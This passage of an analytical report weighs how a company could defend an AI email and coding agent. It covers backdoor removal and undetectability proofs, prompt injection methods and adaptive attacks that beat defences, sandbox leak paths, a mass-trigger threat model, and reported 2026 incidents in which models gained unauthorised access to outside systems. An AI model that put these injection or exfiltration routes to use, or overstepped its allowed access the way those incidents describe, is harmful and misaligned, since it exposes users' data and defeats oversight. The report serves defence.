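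Training away the second backdoor then removed most of what was left of the original. In one version of this step, the model learned to ignore the trigger and continue the user's task, and the original backdoor's success rate ended up below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, the model learned to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action, which worked in 14 of 18 runs. The first version looks better, though it lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

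The original backdoor never survived in full when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't match its type on purpose, but could repeat the procedure with several types.

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. With two to four present, adding the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Then training the defender's backdoor away still brought the success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In a separate test, the researchers assumed the defender had found one of the original triggers. Training the model to ignore that trigger also disabled the others in 52 of 60 cases.

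These results are encouraging, but the company would have trouble knowing whether the procedure had worked on Heron. The researchers could measure its success because they had planted the original backdoors and knew the triggers. The company would see an agent that behaves normally both before and after the procedure. An attack success rate just under 5% may also be too high if an attacker can email the trigger a hundred times, since the backdoor could still fire about five times.

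Removal can also stop the harmful action while the model still reacts internally to the trigger. Huang and colleagues found traces of this reaction in the middle layers of a model they had treated. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar separation between detecting a trigger and acting on it, in models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The internal features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch, but the researchers could suppress the switch by turning off other features. It isn't clear whether the leftover traces are dangerous. Later fine-tuning might reconnect them to an action, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

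The researchers used one model and one test environment for all their experiments. Their poisoned examples also taught the model to state in its reasoning that it had detected a trigger, which a real attacker would probably avoid. The researchers think these statements help explain the rerouting, so a backdoor without them might respond differently.

Any removal method that changes the weights also breaks the match with X's signature, and X's published test results would no longer describe the model the company runs.

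### What the undetectability theorems prove

Goldwasser and colleagues first proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are impossible to detect even in principle. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) defines what "undetectable" means in such proofs. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test for telling a backdoored model from an honestly trained one does only negligibly better than guessing. The test can only send inputs and read outputs in the black-box version of this definition, but can also examine all the weights in the white-box version.

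Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box proof uses digital signatures, the same mathematics that X uses to sign Heron. The attacker builds a signature check into the model, and the backdoor activates only if the input carries a signature made with the attacker's private key. Nobody without that key can forge the signature, so they can't find a working trigger, however many inputs they try. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography already depends on them.

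This result means that testing alone can't guarantee a model has no backdoor. Inspecting the model's internals could still reveal one, because the signature check might be visible there.

The white-box proof is stronger but covers far fewer models. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), it applies only to networks with a single layer of weights drawn at random from a known distribution. The attacker draws weights that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Finding it would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is too hard for any computer. Heron has many layers, and training has shaped its weights, so the proof doesn't cover it.

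Later work has removed some of these restrictions. One proof extends white-box undetectability to language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. Khilar reports that another proof covers trained image classifiers.

Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors are computationally undetectable, so someone with unlimited computing power might still find them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, from July 2026, presents backdoors that would stay hidden even from that person. As a group, backdoored models are so similar to clean ones that a model's weights contain almost no evidence of which kind it is. According to Khilar, the result covers one class of deep feedforward networks, in which information passes through the layers in one direction.

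These theorems prove that certain undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that every backdoor is undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in its own tests. The backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs let an attacker change a model's answer by slightly altering the input, whereas a backdoor that harmed the company would have to make the email agent produce a complete and correctly formatted tool call.

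Khilar points out that the proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Someone who poisons web pages or sells bad training data has much less control, because ordinary training determines how the model stores the backdoor. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this limits what such an attacker can hide. The model has to learn the rule for recognising the trigger from examples. A signature check would be too hard to learn this way, and Kaneko argues that a person with the weights can reconstruct any rule that is learnable.

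The theorems are therefore most relevant if X is dishonest, or if an insider controls how X produces its weights. The company can't rule out that kind of backdoor by inspecting Heron, however good scanners become. But the proofs only cover what someone can learn from the model before the trigger appears. When a backdoor makes the agent send customer data to a stranger, the harness receives an ordinary tool call, which a monitor like the one that caught SilentCall can check.

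## Why prompt injection works on models from every publisher

Even if the company could prove that its copy of Heron is X's original and has no backdoor, a customer's email could still hijack the agent. Prompt injection exploits the ability to follow instructions written in ordinary language, which every publisher deliberately trains into its models, so it works even if nobody has planted anything in the weights.

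### One sequence of text

An employee types, "Answer this morning's email about the late delivery." In the email, a customer asks where a parcel is. Below the signature is a request, in white letters, for the reader to send last month's order list to an outside address.

The harness adds the email to the prompt, and the model typically receives the text without its colour. The company's rules, the employee's request and the stranger's request are now one sequence of tokens. The model would usually search for the parcel next, but if the white paragraph reads enough like part of the job, it may open the order list and then email it to the stranger. The harness carries out both tool calls because the agent is allowed to open the files and email anyone, and the employee sees the message "I have replied to the customer."

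X can't solve this by training Heron to ignore every instruction in an email, because the company wants the agent to act on some of them, such as a customer's "please send the replacement to my office." The model therefore has to judge which requests belong to the job. Jailbreaks are simpler in this respect, according to *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), because the user is the attacker and the model only has to refuse. An agent that stops work whenever an email looks suspicious also blocks the attack, but the customer never gets an answer.

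*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites research which found that when injected text imitates a user's style, models internally represent it as if the user had written it, even when markers identify it as a tool result. The research also found that this confusion predicts whether the attack will work.

### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Prompt injection resembles an older problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for something harmless, such as a surname. Poorly written software inserts the text into a command of its own, and the database runs the result. The standard fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text as a value to store or look up, whatever it contains.

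David C argues in a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that this history gives people false hope. Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, because they have no separate place for text that they should read but never obey. He thinks prompt injection may never be preventable the way SQL injection is, and advises designers to make it less likely and limit the damage.

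StruQ, a defense against prompt injection, puts instructions and data in separate parts of a structured prompt and trains the model to follow only the instructions. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used a second model to write text for the data part, often disguised as a system message. The attack succeeded in every case they tested. StruQ's format separated instructions from data, but it relied on the model to respect that separation, which the model had only learned to do from examples.

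The large laboratories mostly agree that no complete fix is in sight. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Google expects no single "silver bullet" defence and recommends combining measures. Anthropic reports progress on its browser agent but still describes a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk. These companies sell agents and would benefit from saying the opposite, so their admissions deserve some weight.

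### Tool descriptions, skills and memory

An injection can arrive in a tool description as well as in an email. Tool descriptions are in the prompt whether or not the task needs the tool. If the supplier of the file-search tool added an instruction to its description to also send every reply to a second address, the instruction could affect tasks that don't involve searching files. The model also has good reason to follow tool descriptions, since they explain how to use the tools correctly.

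Skills are even harder to handle because they are instructions that the agent is meant to follow. X could train Heron to treat requests in emails with caution, but Heron couldn't use skills if it treated them the same way. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether to trust a skill. Checking who published a tool or skill helps with that decision, but an honest publisher's file-search tool will still return whatever a stranger wrote in a file.

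Memory lets an injection outlast the message that carried it. If the email agent keeps notes between tasks, a hostile email could lead it to note that a supplier has new bank details. Three weeks later, an employee asks the agent to prepare a payment, and the harness adds the note to the prompt. The email may be gone by then, and the note looks like something the agent worked out itself. This resembles a backdoor, since a later event triggers the harmful behaviour. However, the company can read the notes, which it can't do with weights.

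### What publishers do inside the model

Publishers mainly use three defences: they train models on attacks, teach them to rank sources of instructions, and add classifiers that screen text.

To train a model to resist attacks, the publisher collects injections that fooled it, then rewards it for finishing the user's task without obeying them. Google DeepMind (2025) built an automated system to look for such weaknesses in Gemini because searching by hand was too slow. The trained model gets better at resisting attacks similar to those it was trained on, but it may have learned only what those attacks look like.

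Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, tested this by rewriting 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks. The originals were direct instructions to take a harmful action. The rewrites kept the same goals and positions but presented the action as an ordinary step in the work, after several reasonable tool calls. This rewording alone raised the number of successful attacks from 3 to 10 against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, and from 4 to 26 with a separate guard called TSGuard. Yang and colleagues were promoting their own defence, so they had a reason to choose rewrites that older defences handled badly.

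Ranking means teaching the model that the operator's text outranks the user's and that tool results rank lowest. An attacker can respond by imitating the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. Damianakis and Psounis report a test from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which an automated attacker had 150 attempts at each scenario. The attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios when it could use any technique, and in 64% when Google restricted it to imitating turns. The unrestricted attacker had therefore missed a weakness to imitated turns.

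Ranking also fails when the label correctly identifies who sent the text but someone else wrote it. If an employee pastes a stranger's email into the chat, the harness labels it as the employee's text. Anthropic ran into this problem while training Claude Opus 5.5, according to Damianakis and Psounis. Early versions that had learned to spot injections in tool results became more likely to follow instructions in text that a user pasted.

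A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks text for injections before the main model reads it. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* explains that when the Gemini app's classifier finds something suspicious, the app may leave that content out or decline to use any of it. A classifier can miss an injection that doesn't look like one. It can also block harmless text, which is a problem for an agent whose job is reading email. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that even with no attacker present, two classifiers, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half.

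### What happens when the attacker adapts

Most of these defences looked excellent in their developers' tests, which usually counted how many injections from a fixed list of known ones got through. But a real attacker who fails can change the wording and try again.

Nasr and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. Some of the defences were against jailbreaks and the rest against prompt injection. The automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and used the score to write a better text. The researchers also ran an online competition with over 500 human participants. The table gives the results for the prompt injection defences they tested on agents.

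| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
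| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how MELON worked |

Meta-SecAlign had let through 2% of fixed attacks, and the two prompt-based defences had let through as little as 1%. The researchers also compared automated and human attacks on a selection of scenarios. The automated search broke 69% of them, and the human participants together broke all of them.

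These figures are for very determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, and in the classifier tests the attacker could see how confident the classifier was, which a stranger emailing the company could not. They warn that their results don't rank the defences, because they tested different defences in different ways. The results do show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will hold up.

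Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less to work with. It wasn't told which defence it faced, learned only whether each injection had worked, and had six rounds to improve. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the injections. Across ten defences and five models, the adapted attacks often had much higher success rates than the fixed ones. On an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28% of the adapted ones succeeded. Another filter's failure rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. The attacker did worse against defences that restrict an agent's actions from outside the model without needing to recognise an injection.

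The same study found that the user's request affects the risk. Some tasks stated exactly what to do, some left details such as an amount to a document, and some left the whole action open, as in "do everything on my to-do list at this address." With no defence, the fixed attack hijacked GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of the open-ended tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds. An injected instruction conflicts less with the user's request when the user has already told the agent to do whatever the text says. The company's employees would therefore be safer asking the agent to answer one email about a delivery than asking it to deal with the inbox, whichever publisher's model it runs on.

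### More training attacks and a weaker defence

A publisher might reply that it also trains on thousands of adaptive attacks. In one study, He and colleagues tested whether the number of attacks is a good guide to how well a model resists injection. They ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open-weight models on 560 practice tasks. They kept every injection that worked, then trained each model to resist the ones from one tool. They trained some models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, and others by having them imitate recorded good behaviour.

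Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then tested the trained models on 40 new tasks, using three attacks not included in their training. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of these attacks broke.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
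|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

In three of the four set-ups, the larger collection gave the weaker defence. But two of those gaps were only one or two tasks, and the third, of eight tasks, could arise by chance perhaps one time in ten. On Llama, PISmith's collection was also only 7% larger than RL-Hammer's, so those rows are a poor test of the effect of size. The results suggest that a large collection doesn't guarantee a good defence, but they don't show that more attacks make a defence worse.

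He and colleagues think the reason is repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by using that trick on every task. Both tools are designed to encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer's developers found that it could score as varied by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist little else. Damianakis and Psounis found the same repetition in another automated attacker, where more than 99% of the successful injections claimed some kind of authority.

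To fix this, He and colleagues built PIPETTE, which gives the attack tool an extra reward for techniques it hasn't used before. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 attempts broke at most 4 of the 40 tasks on any of the three PIPETTE-trained models they attacked. Help Net Security notes that the researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, which makes the result more impressive. But the attacks came from a small, 4-billion-parameter model, and nobody has compared the program that judges variety with human judgement.

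Training Llama-3.1-8B on RL-Hammer's and PISmith's attacks also reduced the share of ordinary tasks it completed, from 40% to between 15% and 30%. PIPETTE mostly avoided this drop. Help Net Security suggests that buyers ask a vendor how many distinct techniques its testing covered, how the agent did against hundreds of attempts, and how much of its ordinary work it still finished. The company could ask X the same questions.

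### The case that the publisher matters

Some models are still harder to hijack than others. Damianakis and Psounis ran the same attackers against Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6-35B and Anthropic's hosted Claude Haiku 5.5. The most successful attacker broke 84% of 949 AgentDojo scenarios on the Qwen model, but 5 of the 97 it tried on Haiku. Their own tool, AutoPI, works through a catalogue of 132 ways to phrase an injection and reworks the ones that fail. With more than 500 attempts at each scenario, it broke 6 of the 97 on Haiku.

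This is probably the best evidence for choosing a model by its publisher, because the researchers work at a university and used the same kind of test on both models. They didn't test the strongest current models, and they don't claim that 6 in 97 is the highest success rate an attacker could reach. Qwen3.6-35B itself wrote AutoPI's injections, and a stronger model might have written more effective ones. But even a much higher rate for Haiku would leave a large difference between the two models.

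The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, found a gap in the same direction in September 2025. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. The center is a government body assessing a foreign competitor, and the models it compared are now old. The American agents also sometimes followed the malicious instructions.

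Anthropic's published figures on prompt injection have improved quickly. In its July 2026 system card, the document that reports a model's test results, Anthropic reported that some of Claude Opus 5's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The next table gives figures for several models, nearly all from their publishers' own reports.

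| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% succeeded at the first attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a graphical interface | 17.8% succeeded at the first attempt, without added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | None succeeded |
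| Claude Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan | 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | Known attacks through connectors to other services | A robustness score, where higher is better |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Adaptive attacker with 150 attempts per scenario | 40% of scenarios broken |

Ranking the publishers from this table would be a mistake, because they ran different tests. A publisher that runs harder tests and publishes the results can look worse than one that doesn't. Gemini's 40% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 150 attempts succeeded, while Opus 4.8's 31.5% is the success rate for single attempts. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in one setting, with attacks it already knew, and Nasr and colleagues found that kind of test misleading. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic warns in its card for Opus 5.5 that fixed sets of known attacks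 can give a "false sense of security".

Attack success rates also vary widely between models from the same publisher. VentureBeat reports that in the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% against its Mythos Preview. A company that chose a model only because Anthropic published it could have ended up anywhere in that range. The drop from 31.5% to 0.5% for Opus 4.8 came from safeguards that Anthropic adds around the model. Customers who run the model in their own harness may not get all of those safeguards, so their rate could be closer to 31.5%.

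Opus 5's score of zero in 129 scenarios is very good, but it doesn't prove immunity. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be about 2%. Anthropic also chose the scenarios, and used attacks it knew how to write. The same model's 2.0% on Gray Swan's test shows that some attacks do work on it.

### What a low rate means when attackers can repeat

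An attack that rarely works is still likely to succeed eventually if the attacker can keep trying. For example, one that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a success rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% at one attempt to 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Independent attempts at 4.7% would give about 38% after ten, which is close to the measured rate, and 99% after a hundred, which is far too high. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat gives a rate of 78.6% by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them, whereas independent attempts at 17.8% would have made success practically certain.

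The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success in each of 100 scenarios, an attacker who made 100 attempts at each would break about 63 of them. If instead one scenario broke every time and the other 99 never did, the average rate would still be 1%, but 100 attempts at each would break only one. A publisher could truthfully report 1% in either case, so the company should ask for the rate after many attempts as well as after one.

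Attempts can also build on each other, because an attacker who sees why an injection failed can write a better one. The adaptive attacks work this way. Heron is open-weight, so anybody can download it, build a similar email agent and rewrite an injection until it works. The company would then receive a single email that has already succeeded many times on the attacker's copy. With a hosted model, the attacker could practise through an ordinary account, although the publisher might notice.

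The attacker can also send the same email to every company that uses Heron. But each failed attempt leaves an odd email in the mailbox, and an employee who notices one can warn the others.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated offices and shops, but attackers also used prompt injection on real systems in 2026. In February the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed a weakness in the project behind Cline, a popular coding agent. The project used a bot running on Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports, and a stranger could hijack the bot through the title of a report. Eight days later somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, apparently using credentials obtained through the same weakness. For about eight hours, developers who installed that version also got another agent, OpenClaw, which they hadn't asked for.

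The bot ran an unaltered Claude model from a publisher with some of the industry's best figures for resisting prompt injection, and it read text that anyone on the internet could write. The damage came from how much the bot could access. If it had only been able to label bug reports, the hijacked bot would have mislabelled a few of them.

Ox Security analyzed MCP servers and skills and found that public collections of tools also contain injections, which agents can load. Ox counted what the components contained, so its figures don't measure how many agents loaded them or obeyed the injections.

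Nobody has a reliable count of successful attacks. A hijacked email agent leaves an ordinary-looking message in the outbox, and the company may never connect it with the customer enquiry that contained the attack. Companies that do discover an attack have little reason to announce it. The Cline case became public partly because it led to a software release that thousands of people could examine.

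## What a sandbox can and cannot contain

A sandbox limits what an agent like the hijacked Cline bot can reach, so it can reduce the damage even if nobody notices that the model is misbehaving. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish detailed documentation for the sandboxes in their coding agents. Suppose the company also uses Heron as a coding agent to fix bugs in the website where customers track their orders.

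### The layers of a sandbox

A coding agent does much of its work by running commands, for example to test the website. Each command starts a program, which can start others. Normally the operating system gives all these programs the same rights as the employee who launched the agent, so they can open any file and connect to any address that the employee can. With process isolation, the operating system starts the agent's programs with fewer rights, and any program they start has the same limits.

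Some kinds of isolation are stronger than others. The built-in sandboxes of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use features of the employee's operating system. A container gives the agent its own set of files but usually shares the machine's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a separate computer with its own kernel, which generally makes it harder to break out of.

File rules determine which folders the agent's programs can read or change, and which they can't open. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes how a company can let Codex change a project folder but block access to files whose names end in ".env", where programmers often keep passwords. Both agents also protect their own settings files within a project, because a command that edited those files could loosen the limits on later commands.

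The network layer controls outbound traffic. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested address against a list of approved ones.

The last layer keeps credentials out of the agent's reach. When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, secrets are available during environment setup, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of a real password. When a command sends the placeholder to an approved service, the proxy swaps in the password. A hijacked agent then can't read the password or pass it on, but it can still do anything the login permits on that service.

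| Layer | Example rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Every program the agent starts has the agent's limits | The operating system, or the software that runs the virtual machine |
| File access | Change only the project folder | The operating system |
| Network egress | Connect only to approved addresses | The operating system blocks direct connections, and the proxy checks the rest |
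| Credentials | Log in without seeing the password | The proxy, which holds the real password |

### Why the model can't enforce the rules

The company could instead write "never open the password file" in the system prompt, but Heron can still produce a tool call that breaks that rule. When a sandboxed program tries to open the file, the operating system checks the program's rights. Neither the prompt nor the name of the model's publisher affects that check. Anthropic points out that the sandbox boundary "holds regardless of what the model chose to run".

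Suppose Heron tries to upload the website's database password to an unapproved address. A backdoor might have activated because the code mentions marigolds, or a stranger's bug report might contain a prompt injection. Heron might also have misread a request to back up the settings and picked a public file-sharing site. The proxy refuses the connection in all three cases, so the company doesn't need to know the cause to block the upload. It does need to find the cause afterwards, because replacing the model won't remove a hostile bug report.

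*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, by Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, explains why it is easier to check whether a program may open a particular file than whether a model hides a harmful rule. The file check is an ordinary security decision that software can make the same way every time, whereas inspecting the model means answering an open-ended question about its behaviour.

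If a sandbox allows exceptions, its protection can again depend on a model's judgement. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may try to run it again outside. Depending on the settings, the retry needs approval from a person or a second model, or it runs without any check. Companies can turn these retries off. Codex can also send approval requests to a reviewer model. A second model may catch a bad request, but an attacker can try to mislead that model too.

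### The defaults of two coding agents

The table compares the agents when they run on an employee's own computer. The Claude Code column is based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026. The Codex column is based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* from June, so some details may have changed.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first launch | Off | On |
| What sandboxed commands can change | The working folder and a temporary folder | The working folder and temporary folders |
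| Network access from the sandbox | No approved addresses at first, and the user normally decides on each new one | Off, and Codex asks before running a command that needs it |
| On Windows itself | No sandbox | Has a sandbox |

A company that requires "an agent with a sandbox" could therefore install Claude Code and have no sandbox running. Even after an employee turns the sandbox on, Claude Code by default runs commands without it if a required component is missing. Another setting makes Claude Code refuse to start instead.

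Claude Code's sandbox also lets commands read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless someone blocks access. The sandbox covers only commands. The agent's built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the employee's full access, so a malicious file-search server could read and send files without going through the sandbox. To put all of these behind one boundary, Anthropic suggests running the whole of Claude Code in a container or a similar enclosure.

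These limits come from the harness and the computer, so they don't depend on who published the model. A company that ran Heron inside Codex would get the same sandbox as one that used OpenAI's own model.

### One secret and three networks

Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold for a leak to succeed: the agent has access to a secret, something triggers the harmful behaviour, the agent has the authority to act, the secret has a way out, and the attacker can receive the result.

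Suppose the company forgot to block the file with the database password. An injected instruction leads Heron to read the file and try to send the password to an address the attacker owns. The company could have set up the network in three ways.

With an open network, the upload succeeds. If the company logs connections, it may find the attacker's address in the logs, but only after the attacker has the password.

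A proxy that allows only approved addresses will refuse the upload to the attacker's address. But if the list includes a public code-sharing site that the agent needs for its work, and the agent can post there, it could put the password where the attacker can read it. The proxy would allow the connection because the site is approved, and by default Claude Code's proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that approving a domain as broad as github.com can open a path for leaks. It also warns that hostile code might be able to disguise its destination, because the proxy relies on the address the program supplies.

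Without network access, both uploads fail. But the password can still leave in something a person takes out of the sandbox. For example, Heron could copy it into the website's code, and an employee might publish that code without noticing the password.

| Set-up | Upload to the attacker's address | Upload through an approved site | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open network | Succeeds | Succeeds | Nothing |
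| Approved addresses | Fails, unless the code disguises its destination | Can succeed | Use sites that aren't on the list |
| No network | Fails | Fails | Download packages, read online documentation or test against outside services |

With a hosted model, the harness has to send each prompt to the publisher, including the contents of any file the agent has just read. The password would therefore reach the publisher's servers even if the agent's commands had no network access. If the company runs Heron on its own machines, the prompt doesn't have to leave them.

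A hosted agent may also act from its publisher's machines, where the company's network rules don't apply. Matsuoka describes a 2025 demonstration called ShadowLeak, in which researchers hid instructions in an email to a user who had connected ChatGPT's research agent to Gmail. The agent sent inbox data to the researchers from OpenAI's servers, so the user's computer might have had no record of it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI fixed the problem that August, and Matsuoka doesn't know of any real victims.

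### Harm within the rules

A leak through an approved site breaks none of the sandbox's rules, and the same is true of several other kinds of harm.

An agent that can edit the project folder can also delete everything in it. The company can recover the files if it keeps earlier versions where the agent can't change them. Codex makes the project's version history read-only by default and recommends read-only access to folders without version history. Claude Code leaves most of the history writable, which lets the agent save new versions itself but means the company should keep a copy elsewhere.

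The danger is greater if the agent holds credentials for systems outside the sandbox. In July 2025 an official release of Amazon's coding extension, Amazon Q, included an attacker's instruction telling the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. According to Matsuoka, Amazon found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running. A file sandbox could have protected most of the user's computer from a working version, but it wouldn't have protected cloud resources that the agent had permission to delete.

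Files written inside a sandbox can also cause harm later, when something outside opens them. In May 2026, ordinary malware spread through about 323 JavaScript packages and added itself to the startup settings of coding agents and editors, so it ran again whenever a developer opened the project. Claude Code and Codex protect some such files from sandboxed commands.

They can't protect the website's own code in the same way, because the agent's job is to change it. A backdoor might make Heron leave out the check that stops one customer from seeing another's orders. Heron needs no network access or password to do this. The sandbox can't catch the flaw, which does nothing there, but once the company publishes the new version, anyone on the internet can exploit it. Both CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 and Mada's backdoors concerned flawed code of this kind. OpenAI advises users to review Codex's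 changes and test them as they would a colleague's, though such a review might miss a subtle flaw.

False advice, such as the wrong bank details for a supplier, needs even less access, because a chatbot with no tools can give it.

### The cost of tighter rules

Each restriction also blocks some legitimate work. Without a network, the coding agent can't download a package that the website needs. Codex's cloud version avoids this problem by installing packages during setup, then going offline while the agent works. This works if the project's needs are known in advance, but not if the agent discovers halfway through that it needs something else.

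An approved list is more flexible, but some programs don't work with it. Most database software can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to an approved address, because it doesn't use the proxy. Docker, a common tool for running containers, doesn't work in the sandbox. Users can exempt such programs, but an exempted command runs with the employee's full access. Anthropic warns that a broad exemption may let the agent write a file and then run it outside the sandbox. Strict rules can therefore reduce protection if employees respond by adding exemptions.

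OpenAI's policy for its own use of Codex is a compromise that lets the agent reach expected addresses, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The policy takes up some of employees' time but lets routine work continue.

A sandbox can also make an agent more useful. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents fixed boundaries as an alternative to asking the user about every action. An employee who has to approve 50 harmless commands a day may stop reading the requests, so fewer and more meaningful requests could make the agent both faster and safer.

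The email agent is harder to restrict. It has to read strangers' messages and send replies, so the company can't cut it off from the outside world. A sandbox can keep it away from the rest of the company's computers, but what it can do with the mailbox depends on the permissions the company gives its tools.

### The August 2026 threat analysis

Matsuoka examines an extreme case in which many agents carry the same hidden rule and a later message triggers it in all of them. He calls this "Order 66", after the command in the *Star Wars* films that turns an army against the people it served. The rule could be in a model's weights or in an agent's memory, skills or settings.

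For the attack to cause lasting damage on a large scale, six things have to happen. Somebody plants the rule, it survives until needed, and something triggers it. The agents have the authority to act, they can reach something valuable, and the victims fail to contain the damage or recover in time. The attack also needs a way to reach many agents:

- Many users install the same compromised model or tool, and the attacker later sends out a trigger.
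- The attacker plants the rule in agents that are already running, then sends out a trigger.
- Compromised agents pass the rule or the trigger to other agents.

Preventing any one of the six core conditions stops the attack by every route. A company that can't prevent any of them has to combine defenses that together block all the routes. Checking models before release, for example, doesn't stop someone from later putting a rule into an agent's memory. Blocking the trigger messages leaves the third route open.

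Matsuoka applies this to four kinds of deployment. A local chatbot without tools can produce misleading text but can't delete anything itself. An agent in an isolated sandbox can ruin its own workspace, which the company can restore. A group of agents with shared memory, broad permissions and no protected backups is open to all three routes. If a connected group instead has signed releases, restricted permissions, controls on memory and messages, and protected backups, one agent may still misbehave without causing damage across the whole group.

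He concludes that the threat is hard to rule out across the whole system but "straightforward to constrain at carefully designed system boundaries". A company can't prove that every model, memory and skill is clean, but it can make backups that the agent can't change.

This is a theoretical analysis by one researcher, built mostly from other people's experiments. He derived the results for the four deployments from the controls he assumed, rather than measuring them. He reports that sandboxing stopped one demonstrated attack from spreading between agents, which provides some experimental support. He found no public case of the full attack in the evidence he reviewed up to 5 August 2026. His conclusion also depends on every action going through the controls, which may be harder for companies to achieve than "straightforward" suggests.

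### When containment failed in 2026

Agents run by leading laboratories reached external systems from test environments in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and adds that they compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The outside organisation running the test environment had left internet access open by mistake, so the models didn't have to escape the environment. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

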